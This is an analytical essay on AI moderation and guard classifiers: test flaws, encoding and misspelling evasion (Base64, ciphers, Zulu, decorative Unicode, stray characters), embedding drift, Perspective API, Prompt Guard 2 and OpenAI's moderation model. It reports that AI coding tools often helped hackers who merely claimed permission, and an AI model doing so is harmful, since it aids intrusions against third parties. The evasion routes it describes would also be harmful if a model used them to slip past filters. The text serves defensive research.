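Ahmed and colleagues write that the harmful prompts in Reflex-Guard's main test came from three collections that the classifier had not seen in training. Their description implies that 56% of the test prompts were harmful, but the reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if the share was about 51%, which is the share in the full dataset of 30,568 prompts. The figures may therefore come from a random split of the full dataset, in which case five out of six harmful test prompts would have come from the same source as the training prompts.

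The harmless test prompts came from the same source as the harmless training prompts, so even if the description is right, the test doesn't measure how often the filter would block other kinds of harmless prompts.

According to the paper, 800 of the 2,568 harmful test prompts were in Bengali, although both the embedding model and the training prompts were in English. At 95.9% recall, the filter missed only about 105 prompts in total, so it must have caught at least 695 of the Bengali ones. But the test had no harmless Bengali prompts, so we can't tell whether the filter recognized harm in Bengali or simply flagged the language. A filter that blocked all Bengali would have caught all 800.

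Undecoded Base64 looks nothing like AlpacaEval but mostly passed the filter, so a rule that treats everything unlike AlpacaEval as harmful can't fully explain the results. Still, harmless prompts in Bengali and from several new English sources would be a better test than more attacks.

### Decoding before a guard model

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) also found that decoding helps. In *DecipherGuard*, they added a decoding step to Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta. The step reverses Base64 and one simple cipher, and translates Zulu into English. They also gave the guard some extra training on attack prompts.

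Llama Guard alone caught 2.55% of the harmful prompts in Base64, 4.84% in the cipher and 32.73% in Zulu. Reflex-Guard's far smaller model had nearly the same weakness. With decoding and extra training, Llama Guard caught 98.74%, 84.91% and 76.33%, but its false alarm rate on 2,000 safe prompts rose from 0.13% to 1.12%. At those rates, a million messages with 1,000 unsafe ones would produce about 11,200 false alarms instead of 1,300.

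These figures combine the effects of decoding and extra training, and the training seems to account for most of the improvement. Across ten kinds of attack, only three of which used another encoding or language, Llama Guard caught 57.65% of the prompts with neither remedy. Decoding alone raised this to 76.23%, and extra training alone raised it to 92.31%. Adding decoding to the extra training raised it only slightly further, to 94.05%.

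The trained guard caught an average of 92.31% of prompts across ten kinds of attack, each with the same number of prompts. It must therefore have caught at least 74% of the encoded and Zulu prompts without any decoding or translation, even if it caught every prompt of the other seven kinds. It may have learned to read some of the encoded and Zulu text. But Yang and colleagues used only harmful prompts for the extra training, so the guard may have learned only that strange-looking text is unsafe. Variants of the same underlying requests also appeared in both training and testing, which makes the test easier.

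Testing the filter on harmless encoded text would distinguish between these explanations, but the safe prompts were all in plain English, as they were for Reflex-Guard. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the running time of the decoding step to future work.

Guards without such extra training don't seem to flag text just for looking encoded. In *Unread or Unenforced*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard did so. They gave both guards 100 harmful prompts in each of 19 altered forms, and neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 in any genuine cipher.

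A guard may miss an encoded prompt because it never recovers the content, or because it recovers the content and still labels it safe. Decoding can fix the first problem, while the second needs better safety training. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of the harmful content in the guards' internal activations. When they inserted invisible characters into readable text, each guard seemed to recover the content of about 7 or 8 of the 100 prompts and let them through anyway. For genuine ciphers, the method wasn't sensitive enough to distinguish the two problems.

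A decoder also works only on encodings that someone has built into it, so it has the same basic weakness as a word list, even though the classifier behind it compares meanings. Reflex-Guard's decoder covers Base64, and DecipherGuard's covers two encodings and one language. Developers can add more, but each new rule brings another chance of changing harmless text by mistake.

### When the embedding model changes

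An embedding filter can also fail on familiar text if the operator updates the embedding model. The individual numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning, so two models can represent the same relationships between texts with completely different numbers.

Suppose an update rotates every embedding in the toy example by 90 degrees. The similarity between any two texts embedded with the new model is the same as before, so the new model is as good as the old one. But a text that was at (0.8, 0.6) is now at (−0.6, 0.8). If the filter's database still contains the old embedding, an exact copy of the stored example scores 0 and passes.

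Even a change of settings can cause this. Cloudflare offers the model that Reflex-Guard uses with a choice between averaging the token vectors and using only the vector of a special first token. Cloudflare's *bge-small-en-v1.5* page warns that the two kinds of embedding are not compatible. The Reflex-Guard paper describes averaging, but the configuration file in BAAI's *bge-small-en-v1.5* turns averaging off and uses the first token. This difference wouldn't affect the results if the software handled training and test prompts the same way. But someone who rebuilt the embedding step from the paper's description and kept the original classifier could end up with a filter that doesn't work.

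*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, the simulation of such an update, used logistic regression on embeddings of 10,000 news-site comments to detect toxic ones. When the researchers altered the test embeddings, the classifier's AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level. Its confidence was above 80% in 72% of its wrong verdicts.

The size of the change that caused this is less certain. The paper equates a drift of 0.02 with a turn of about 1 degree, but its formula for random drift applies noise of that size to each of 896 numbers separately. The noise then has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, enough to turn an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. The classifier may therefore be much less fragile than the paper suggests.

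Another result is also hard to explain. In one version of the experiment, the researchers shifted all embeddings by the same vector. This should change every score by nearly the same amount and barely change their order. AUC depends only on that order, yet the paper reports that it collapsed there too.

The researchers also note that real updates may not resemble their simulated drift. Some updates may change embeddings less than the simulation did, and a switch to an unrelated model would change them completely. They recommend retraining the classifier with every update and checking it on fresh labeled examples. For a nearest-example filter, the operator would need to re-embed all the stored examples with the new model and choose a new threshold.

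## Altered spelling: Perspective API's move from word pieces to characters

Embedding models, like most language models, read text that a tokenizer has split into pieces. Changing a single letter can change those pieces, so a misspelling that a reader would understand can confuse a classifier. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, tried to solve this problem with a classifier that reads text byte by byte. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe how it works and how they tested it.

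Perspective API is a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers including the New York Times used it in their comment sections.

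### How a fixed vocabulary splits words

Before training a language model, developers usually fix a vocabulary of tokens, often 32,000 to 256,000 of them. One common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain in several pieces.

If a vocabulary contains "doctor", "doc" and "ter" but not the misspelling "docter", the tokenizer keeps "doctor" as one token and splits "docter" into "doc" and "ter". The model has a separate vector for each token. It learned the vector for "doctor" from many sentences about medicine, but it learned the vector for "ter" from the ends of unrelated words, and it has rarely seen "doc" and "ter" together.

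A very common misspelling may get a token of its own. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "teh", which occurs often on the web. Rarer mistakes can produce odd fragments. If someone leaves out the space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"), the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", so "ns" contains letters from both words.

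Such fragments can do more damage than unusual vocabulary. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) tested a standard word-piece classifier on 3,000 tweets. On the original tweets, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 97.5 out of 100. Replacing words with slang hardly changed the score, and heavy use of abbreviations lowered it by 0.65 points. Inserting stray characters at a rate of 15% lowered it to 81.2. The training data probably included the slang and abbreviations, but few of the fragments that the stray characters produced.

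### Reading bytes and learning the groups

Computers usually store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the most common encoding, a basic Latin letter takes one byte and a character in most other scripts takes two or three. A model that reads bytes needs a vocabulary of only 256 entries to represent any text. Changing "doctor" to "docter" alters one of the word's six bytes.

Byte sequences are much longer than token sequences, which makes a model slower, and a single byte carries little meaning. *Charformer* (Tay, Tran and colleagues, 2021) addressed both problems with a layer that learns to group bytes. Jigsaw's classifier uses this layer.

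The layer first gives each byte a vector and mixes in some information from neighbouring bytes. It then divides the text in four ways, into blocks of one, two, three or four bytes, and averages the vectors in each block. For example, "doctor" becomes "do", "ct" and "or" with blocks of two, and "doc" and "tor" with blocks of three. The letter "c" therefore belongs to the candidate blocks "c", "ct", "doc" and "doct".

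Next, the layer gives each candidate a score p and turns the four scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of the block of size b is

w_b = e^(p_b) / (e^(p₁) + e^(p₂) + e^(p₃) + e^(p₄)).

If the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 0, the weights are about 8%, 22%, 61% and 8%. The new vector for "c" is the weighted average of the four block vectors, so here it mostly represents "doc". Finally, the layer averages each pair of neighbouring positions, which halves the sequence length.

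The rest of the network then processes the result like any other series of tokens. Training adjusts the scoring along with everything else, so the model can change its groupings when it learns a new task, which a fixed vocabulary doesn't allow.

The four blocks that contain "c" are the same in "docter" as in "doctor". An extra or missing letter is more disruptive because it shifts the boundaries of all later blocks. Mixing in neighbouring bytes at the start makes the exact boundaries less important.

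Reading bytes seems to help accuracy more than learning to group them. On Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from news sites, Tay and colleagues report 81.2% accuracy for a word-piece model, 82.8% for a similar model that read bytes and 83.0% for one that also learned to group them. The grouping mainly saves time. In Jigsaw's tests, the grouping layer and a smaller network together raised training speed from 18.3 to 26.5 steps per second.

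### The spelling test

Lees and colleagues trained their classifier on 38 million labeled comments in many languages. To test it on altered spelling, they used a program to replace random letters in English comments from Civil Comments with substitutes that people could still read. The program replaced from 0 to 50% of the letters, and the models got no extra training for the test.

If each letter has a 30% chance of being altered, a six-letter word keeps its normal spelling with probability 0.7⁶, or about 12%. At 50%, the probability is under 2%. The familiar token will therefore rarely appear in a word-piece model's input, but even at 50%, half the letters are still in place on average, and a byte-level model can use them.

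The test compared four models: the older Perspective API, a version of Google's BERT with a vocabulary built from online comments, the multilingual word-piece model mT5-small, and the smaller version of Jigsaw's new classifier. Lees and colleagues used AUC, reported as a percentage, to measure how well each model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

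The four models did about equally well on the original comments. All of them got worse as the share of altered letters rose, but the byte-level model did best at every rate above zero.

Lees and colleagues then trained two of the models further on comments with 30% of the letters altered. The byte-level model reached an AUC of 86.0, which they describe as a full recovery. The word-piece model, mT5-small, reached 84.5, 2.1 points below its score on unaltered text. With suitable examples, it could also learn to handle most of the altered spelling.

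"Full recovery" may overstate the result, however. The models got their original scores before training on any Civil Comments data, which the extra training used. Some of the improvement could have come from learning how the Civil Comments annotators judged comments, and training on unaltered Civil Comments might have raised the original scores too.

AUC can also stay high while a classifier misses more toxic comments, because it doesn't depend on the classification threshold. Suppose two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.8, two harmless ones score 0.3 and 0.2, and altered spelling halves every score. The toxic comments still rank above the harmless ones, so the AUC remains 100. But with a threshold of 0.5, recall falls from 100% to zero. On a real website, most harmless comments have normal spelling, so altered toxic comments would also have to outscore unaltered harmless ones.

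The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading bytes either. Jigsaw's classifier was pretrained on 4.6 billion messages and comments, while mT5 was pretrained on general web pages. The BERT model was also pretrained on the comments and still did worse than Jigsaw's, but it had a different design.

Altıntaş and colleagues separated these factors by training 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers. They asked the models simple questions, altered the text and measured what fraction of its accuracy each model lost. The byte-level model lost 4% with English spelling errors, compared with an average of 11%. With other noise in English, such as scanning errors, it lost 14%, close to the average of 15%.

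The most robust model was TokenMonster, a word-piece model that lost 17% on average across all the tests, compared with 22% for the byte-level model and an average of 24% for all 14 models. Its tokenizer limits how many ways it can split the same word, for example when the capitalization or spacing changes. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains TokenMonster's success. If so, some of the weakness of word pieces comes from how developers usually choose them and could be fixed without switching to bytes.

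### Mixed languages

People often switch languages within a comment, which can be hard for a classifier built for one language. Lees and colleagues selected comments in which two or more languages each made up at least a quarter of the text. Some came from a public competition and the rest from Perspective's own traffic.

| Model | Parameters | AUC, competition | AUC, Perspective traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
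| BERT with comment vocabulary | 235 million | 92.4 | 81.1 |
| mT5-small | 148 million | 92.9 | 86.6 |
| mT5-base | 278 million | 93.9 | 87.3 |
| Jigsaw's classifier, smaller | 102 million | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| Jigsaw's classifier, larger | 268 million | 94.5 | 90.2 |

The larger byte-level model was the best on both sets, while the smaller one came last of these five on the competition comments. The fairest comparison is with mT5-base, which is about the same size as the larger model and trailed it by 0.5 points on one set and 2.9 on the other. At least 97% of the comments in each set included some English, so the results provide little evidence about mixtures without English, such as Arabic and French.

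All these models did much better than the older Perspective API, which scored 75.2 and 71.6. It used separate models for each language and did not support all the languages in the test.

Training data can matter more than the way a model reads text. Jigsaw's training comments included Hindi in Latin letters, and on such comments the word-piece model mT5-base reached an AUC of 96.7, compared with 95.4 for the smaller byte-level model and 96.8 for the larger one. By contrast, the safety classifier that Kabir and colleagues trained only on Bangla script had trouble with romanised text.

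### Familiar spelling, different comments

Lees and colleagues also used CivilComments-WILDS, which tests whether a classifier works equally well on comments about different groups of people. It contains 450,000 comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities, such as female, Muslim and Black (*WILDS*, 2020). The spelling is normal, but the mix of comments shifts, because the classifier trains on all the comments together but is tested on each group separately.

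An earlier word-piece model had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but its accuracy was only 56.0% in its worst group of comments. It did badly on toxic comments in general, which were a minority of the training data. Training it on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments raised accuracy in the worst group to 69.2% but lowered the average to 89.8%.

The smaller version of Jigsaw's classifier had an accuracy of 94.2% on average and 82.6% in its worst group. But mT5-small, which doesn't read bytes, did almost as well, at 94.0% and 81.8%, so reading bytes can't explain most of the improvement. Lees and colleagues say the source of the improvement is unclear and suggest that larger models and more multilingual training may have helped.

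The figures of 56.0% and 82.6% may not measure the same thing. *WILDS* splits each of the eight identities into toxic and harmless comments and reports the lowest accuracy among the 16 resulting groups. Lees and colleagues describe their figure as the lowest among the eight identities. If a classifier correctly labels 12 of 20 toxic comments and 76 of 80 harmless ones for one identity, its accuracy is 88% for that identity overall but 60% for the toxic comments. Later papers that still use the test, such as *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), report the lowest accuracy among the 16 groups.

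Byte-level reading gave no advantage on tweets labeled for hatred of women and immigrants, a narrower category than toxicity. Without extra training, mT5-base had an F1 score of 57.7, compared with 55.1 for the larger byte-level model. This is unsurprising, because a model that recognizes misspelled words still has to learn what counts as hateful.

### When every symbol changes

A byte-level model handles "docter" because most of its bytes match those in "doctor". It loses this advantage when an encoding replaces every symbol.

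A decorative Unicode letter, such as a circled "d", looks like a "d" to a reader, but UTF-8 stores it as three bytes that it never uses for ordinary letters. In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, the byte-level model lost 53% of its accuracy on text with such styling, the same as the average for all 14 models. XGLM lost only 11% because its tokenizer applies Unicode normalisation first, but this also means it can't reproduce the decorative letters or tell them apart from ordinary ones.

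Base64 changes the text even more. It regroups the bits of the original bytes, so the encoded form of "doctor" shares no pair of neighbouring letters with the word. A byte-level model can process the string, but it can relate it to "doctor" only if it has learned the connection from examples. Jigsaw's test altered at most 50% of letters and did not include encodings like Base64.

A byte-level model can learn new symbols from examples, but someone has to collect and label them first. Lees and colleagues trained several models on hateful messages that used emoji and then tested them on 3,930 short statements. The smaller byte-level model labeled 90.0% correctly, compared with 86.8% for mT5-base. They suggest that the byte-level model could adjust its groupings to the emoji during this training.

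### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw began using the larger byte-level model on December 9, 2021, for ten languages that Perspective had not properly supported before, including Arabic, Japanese and Korean. English, the language of the spelling test, initially stayed on the old system, with the new model available as an experimental option.

As of early December 2026, Perspective API is still running. Jigsaw writes in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will remain active until December 31, 2026. It cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and offers users no direct help with moving to another service.

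After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat the tests on the live service. Repeating them was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained its models without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which researchers resubmitted a standard set of prompts after such a change. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to preserve some record.

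No single service has taken Perspective's place. Hartmann and colleagues discuss several alternatives, none of which they consider good enough as a scientific measuring tool:

- Detoxify is an open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did.
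- Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guard models that developers can run themselves. The developer describes the unwanted content in a prompt, so the definition can vary from one user to the next.

Some websites have moved to general language models. Discourse, which makes forum software and had a Perspective plugin, says its customers now use an AI feature that each community can adapt to its own rules.

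Many of these replacements read word pieces, so altered spelling is still a problem. Larger models don't automatically solve it. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokenizer, the average loss of accuracy was 26%, 26% and 22%, respectively.

Developers can instead repair the spelling before the text reaches the tokenizer. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier with a step that reverses common substitutions, repairs spacing and leaves web addresses and numbers alone. In a test on 520 prompts, six kinds of altered spelling lowered the classifier's macro-F1 from 0.496 to 0.405 on average. The repair step recovered about three quarters of this loss and reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8.7% to 3.0%. The developers chose not to restore missing Polish accents.

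### What Meta changed in Llama Prompt Guard 2

Meta kept word pieces in Llama Prompt Guard 2 but changed both the tokenizer and the training. This small classifier labels prompts "malicious" or "benign" according to whether they are prompt attacks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. It doesn't check for harmful content. According to Meta's 2025 model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the modified tokenizer resists tricks with spacing and broken-up tokens. The card includes no explanation of how the tokenizer works and no separate test of it.

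The change in training concerns text unlike the training data. It uses a quantity called energy, which researchers had proposed as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier first computes a raw score f for each label and then converts these scores into probabilities. The energy of a prompt is

E = −log(e^(f_benign) + e^(f_malicious)).

If the raw scores are 8 for "benign" and 0 for "malicious", the energy is about −8 and the probability of "benign" is 99.97%. With scores of 2 and 0, the energy is about −2.1 and the probability is 88%. Meta added a penalty for harmless training prompts with very negative energy, which discourages extreme scores. According to Meta, the penalty keeps the classifier from fitting the harmless examples too closely and makes it more precise on unfamiliar data.

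Meta tested the model on a private benchmark built from different datasets than the training data. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, recall on English prompts was 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard and 97.5% for the new one. The AUC rose only from 98.7 to 99.8.

Such a large difference in recall is possible because a few harmless prompts with very high scores hardly affect the AUC. Suppose 2% of harmless prompts score higher than every attack, and the rest score lower. The AUC is 98. But to keep false alarms to 1%, the operator has to set the threshold above all the attacks, so recall is zero.

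Meta credits the new training objective for the improvement in recall, but Meta also expanded the training data and changed the tokenizer, and the card doesn't report the effect of each change separately. Meta warns that attackers may find ways around the classifier and recommends training it further on examples from the application where it will run.

In its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, Meta still tells developers to use this version. Like the first version, it accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so developers have to split longer prompts and check each part. Altered spelling usually breaks words into more tokens, so a prompt full of it reaches the limit sooner.

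## Training on real traffic: OpenAI's 2022 moderation model

A moderation classifier learns what counts as harmful from labeled examples. Public datasets of these examples are easy to get, but they can look very different from the traffic on a real service. OpenAI faced this problem when it built the classifier for the moderation service it launched in 2022. Markov and colleagues describe how the company collected better examples from its own traffic. Their method is good at finding more of the harms that the classifier can already partly detect, but it would probably miss unsafe text in a format that the classifier scores as safe.

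### Public examples and production traffic

The classifier is a small GPT model that gives each text eight scores instead of generating an answer. Five scores cover the broad categories of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover especially severe kinds of sexual content, hate and violence.

The public collections mostly contained short texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter. OpenAI's production traffic, the text its customers sent, was usually much longer and included prompts that show a model several solved examples before the real task. *Opir* (2026), a paper on a newer safety classifier, points to a similar problem, citing a 2023 finding that toxicity classifiers trained on social media did substantially worse on real conversations with a chatbot.

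Markov and colleagues trained the classifier on three increasingly large sets of examples and tested each version on production traffic. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises. Suppose a test has two unsafe texts, which get the highest and third-highest scores. Precision is 1 when the filter has caught one of them and 2/3 when it has caught both, so the average is about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about the share of unsafe texts in the test, which is close to 0 for a rare category.

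| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 production examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The production examples helped more than the synthetic ones in seven of the eight categories, even though there were fewer of them. The difference was largest for self-harm, for which OpenAI had struggled to find public data. But public and production texts differ in topic as well as format, and the public collections often define harm differently.

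A comparison with Perspective API suggests that classifiers do best on data similar to their training data. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on OpenAI's test set, while Perspective did better in four of five categories on Jigsaw's test set, even though OpenAI had trained its classifier on half of Jigsaw's training data.

OpenAI also tried to make use of 100,000 production texts that nobody had labeled. During training, a helper network g looks at the classifier's internal representation of each text and tries to give public and production texts different scores. The classifier learns to minimize

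classification loss + 0.01 × |average g(public) − average g(production)|,

while the helper tries to make the difference as large as possible. This pushes the classifier towards features that the two kinds of text share. With only public labels, the method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the classifier had 60,000 labeled production texts, the gain was tiny (0.621 to 0.632), and the score for hate fell from 0.843 to 0.818. Unlabeled text is therefore a useful stopgap, but labels are better.

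### Choosing which texts to label

Labeling random production texts is inefficient because so few are unsafe. OpenAI found a rate of 0.04% for self-harm, so people would have to read about 2,500 prompts to find one example. The rate for hateful threats was 0.017%, or about one in 5,900.

OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the texts that people label next. The company took a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and ran the classifier on it. It then selected texts in three ways:

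- at random, so that some of the training data would still reflect ordinary traffic
- from texts that scored above a threshold, because these were likely to be unsafe
- from texts that scored close to 0.5, because the classifier was least certain about them

To test active learning, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 production texts, people labeled about 2,000 chosen by active learning, and the classifier was retrained. They repeated the procedure with purely random selection. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were unsafe, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Depending on the category, active learning found 10 to 22 times as many unsafe texts. Markov and colleagues report that active learning can improve performance by up to 10 times in rare categories.

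The 22-fold gain for hateful threats is based on very few texts. Such threats made up 0.03% of the random sample, or about 2 of roughly 6,000 texts, compared with about 40 of those chosen by active learning. One more threat in the random sample would have lowered the ratio to about 13. The 17-fold gain for sexual content is more reliable because it is based on more texts, about 1,500 compared with 90.

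### Unsafe texts that score near zero

Active learning depends on the classifier giving unsafe texts at least a middling score. Suppose one message in a million is unsafe and written in an unfamiliar format, and the classifier scores such messages near zero. Selecting messages with high scores or scores near 0.5 will never find them, so only random selection can find them.

A random sample of 100,000 messages contains 0.1 such messages on average. The probability that it contains at least one is

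1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

People would have to label about 3 million messages for a 95% chance of finding one of these unsafe messages, and one example may not be enough to teach a classifier a new format. But a service with 100 million messages a day would receive about 100 of them daily.

The operator's tests probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. OpenAI's validation set had about 5,500 production texts, so it would almost certainly contain no such messages, and measured recall would be the same whether or not the filter caught them.

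Lewis and Gale (1994) described this weakness in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, which presents a method for selecting the texts a classifier is least certain about. They noted that without a good initial classifier, finding any examples of a rare class may take a long period of random sampling.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call confident mistakes of this kind "unknown unknowns". In their example, a classifier learns from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Color alone separates the two groups, so the classifier may confidently label a white dog as a cat. Active learning can't find such mistakes because the classifier isn't uncertain about them.

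Their solution is to group confidently classified items by their features and have a person check some from each group. An algorithm then assigns more checks to the groups where mistakes turn up, while still sampling the others occasionally. This relies on mistakes clustering, as the white dogs do.

Encoded text seems well suited to this approach, because an unusual mix of characters is easy to detect. Suppose 1,000 of every million messages are in the unfamiliar format and one of those is unsafe. People who sampled only from that group would find one unsafe message per 1,000 labeled, instead of one per million. But the features have to separate the format from ordinary text. Reflex-Guard's embeddings might not, since they placed undecoded Base64 close to harmless prompts. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their method on images and on classifying the sentiment and subjectivity of text, so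 it still needs testing for moderation.

### Learning the template instead of the harm

Even in familiar formats, a classifier can learn the wrong patterns if its training labels are unbalanced. Markov and colleagues found that their model could come to treat any text of the form "X is hateful" as hate. The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the classifier could label the phrase alone as hate. It also gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets.

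To find such shortcuts, the researchers removed tokens from training examples as long as the classifier's score stayed at 0.8 or above. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. They estimate that about 97% of the remaining tokens were unsafe. The other 3% included punctuation, long passages that the model seemed to have memorized, and meaningless fragments of words written with typos or extra spaces.

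OpenAI addressed this by adding pairs of contrasting examples. It filled in templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people, which makes the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which makes it harmless. Both versions contain the insult and the word "black", so neither is enough to determine the label. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the average area under the precision-recall curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551.

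The same technique could help with encodings. For example, DecipherGuard's extra training used only harmful prompts, and developers could add harmless texts in the same encodings.

Adding synthetic text doesn't always help, though. The score for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093 with the 69,000 examples. In another experiment, the classifier got worse when OpenAI generated twice as many synthetic examples as it had labeled examples and labeled them by what the prompt had asked for, without having people check them.

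### Detecting changes in traffic

A classifier trained on last year's traffic may not fit this year's. Prompts change over time and differ between regions and groups of users, as *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes. Operators therefore need a way to tell when to update the classifier.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines five alarms for a toxicity classifier. They track the mix of character sequences in the text, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, its toxicity scores, and the share of comments that are toxic but missed. If any of these changes too much, the system updates the classifier with 800 examples. The system favors toxic comments with low scores, harmless comments with high scores, and comments the classifier is uncertain about.

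In one test, the researchers trained the classifier on older comments from Civil Comments and tested it on newer ones. In the other, they trained it on Jigsaw's data and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be difficult for classifiers. In both tests, the alarm for missed toxic comments went off, but the alarm for character sequences did not. On DynaHate, the character-sequence reading was 0.28, just below the alarm's threshold of 0.30.

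The update raised toxic recall from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. The researchers chose thresholds to reach 85% recall where possible, using Jigsaw comments for the old classifier and DynaHate comments for the updated one. Choosing a new threshold for the old classifier might have produced much of the DynaHate gain, but they didn't test this.

The higher recall on DynaHate came with more false alarms. The published figures imply that the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged rose from about 63% to 71%, and that 55% of the test comments were toxic. The updated classifier was right 60% of the time, only slightly better than the 55% it would have scored by flagging everything. On Civil Comments, the false positive rate stayed at about 21%.

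Xin and colleagues also compared their selection of examples with a random selection balanced between toxic and harmless comments. Random selection had lower recall in both tests, yet reportedly missed fewer toxic comments. Both results can't be right if the methods were tested on the same comments, so it's unclear how much their selection helped.

The main difficulty with unfamiliar formats is that the alarm for missed comments needs correct labels. Xin and colleagues suggest that live services could use delayed human reviews or other indirect signs instead. The uncertainty alarm doesn't need labels, but confident scores near zero would lower average uncertainty rather than raise it.

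*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a system that needs no labels during monitoring. Sandoval and Topcu point out that the share of traffic a filter blocks does not measure the harm it lets through, so their system uses the classifier's internal numbers to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. It raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become more common. In each test, they gradually added one of ten kinds of harm that the monitor had not trained on. It detected all ten, but typically only once the new material made up about 11.5% of traffic. The tests used new topics but did not include new encodings, and a format used in one message in a million would be far too rare to set off such an alarm.

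### OpenAI's moderation service today

Only about 5% of the training examples for OpenAI's 2022 classifier were not in English. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced a replacement based on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the new model scored 42% better on an internal test of 40 languages, with gains of 6.4 times in Telugu and 5.6 times in Bengali. If these gains are in the area under the precision-recall curve, which can't exceed 1, the previous model scored at most 0.16 in Telugu and 0.18 in Bengali.

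OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 27, 2025 as the shutdown date for the older text-only models. The 2024 version was still current in June 2026, when OpenAI published *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). OpenAI developed that version by again combining real traffic, active learning, expert labels and synthetic examples.

On the public test set that OpenAI also used in 2022, the area under the precision-recall curve for harassment rose from 0.619 with the old model to 0.832 with the newer one. It fell from 0.797 to 0.790 for hate and from 0.970 to 0.950 for sexual content. The biggest improvements may therefore have been in other languages and in categories where the old model was weak. These figures date from the newer model's release, and a model can score higher on a public test if its training data included the test examples.

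The service also has gaps in the formats it covers. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide explains that it accepts text and images but not audio. When an AI model uses software tools, the service can check what the model sends to a tool and what comes back, but not the tool's name or description. If a developer submits an image without text, seven of the 13 categories automatically get a score of 0, because they apply only to text. This looks like a very safe score but really means that the service didn't check. (A separate field lists the types of input that each score covers.)

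OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns developers that they may need to adjust their thresholds when it upgrades the model.

### What attackers wrote

Unfamiliar encodings are only one of the methods attackers use, and perhaps a minor one. In *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), Cisco Talos reports finding no sophisticated encoding in records of how hackers had used AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The hackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the models often complied, although some refused or asked for proof.

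This is weak evidence about moderation filters. The records show how AI coding tools responded, but they don't separate a model's own refusals from the actions of any filters around it. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers exposed the records online by accident. The records may therefore overrepresent careless attackers, and people who use encodings may be better at hiding their activity.

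Still, more training on real traffic can't easily solve the problem of false claims of permission. A professional security tester and an intruder can send the same message, and a labeler couldn't tell which of them wrote it.

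## Ten public guard models on familiar and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guard models, partly on requests that came with a professional-sounding reason. Guard models are language models, so they should judge such requests better than simple classifiers do. The most accurate of the ten, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of newly written ones.

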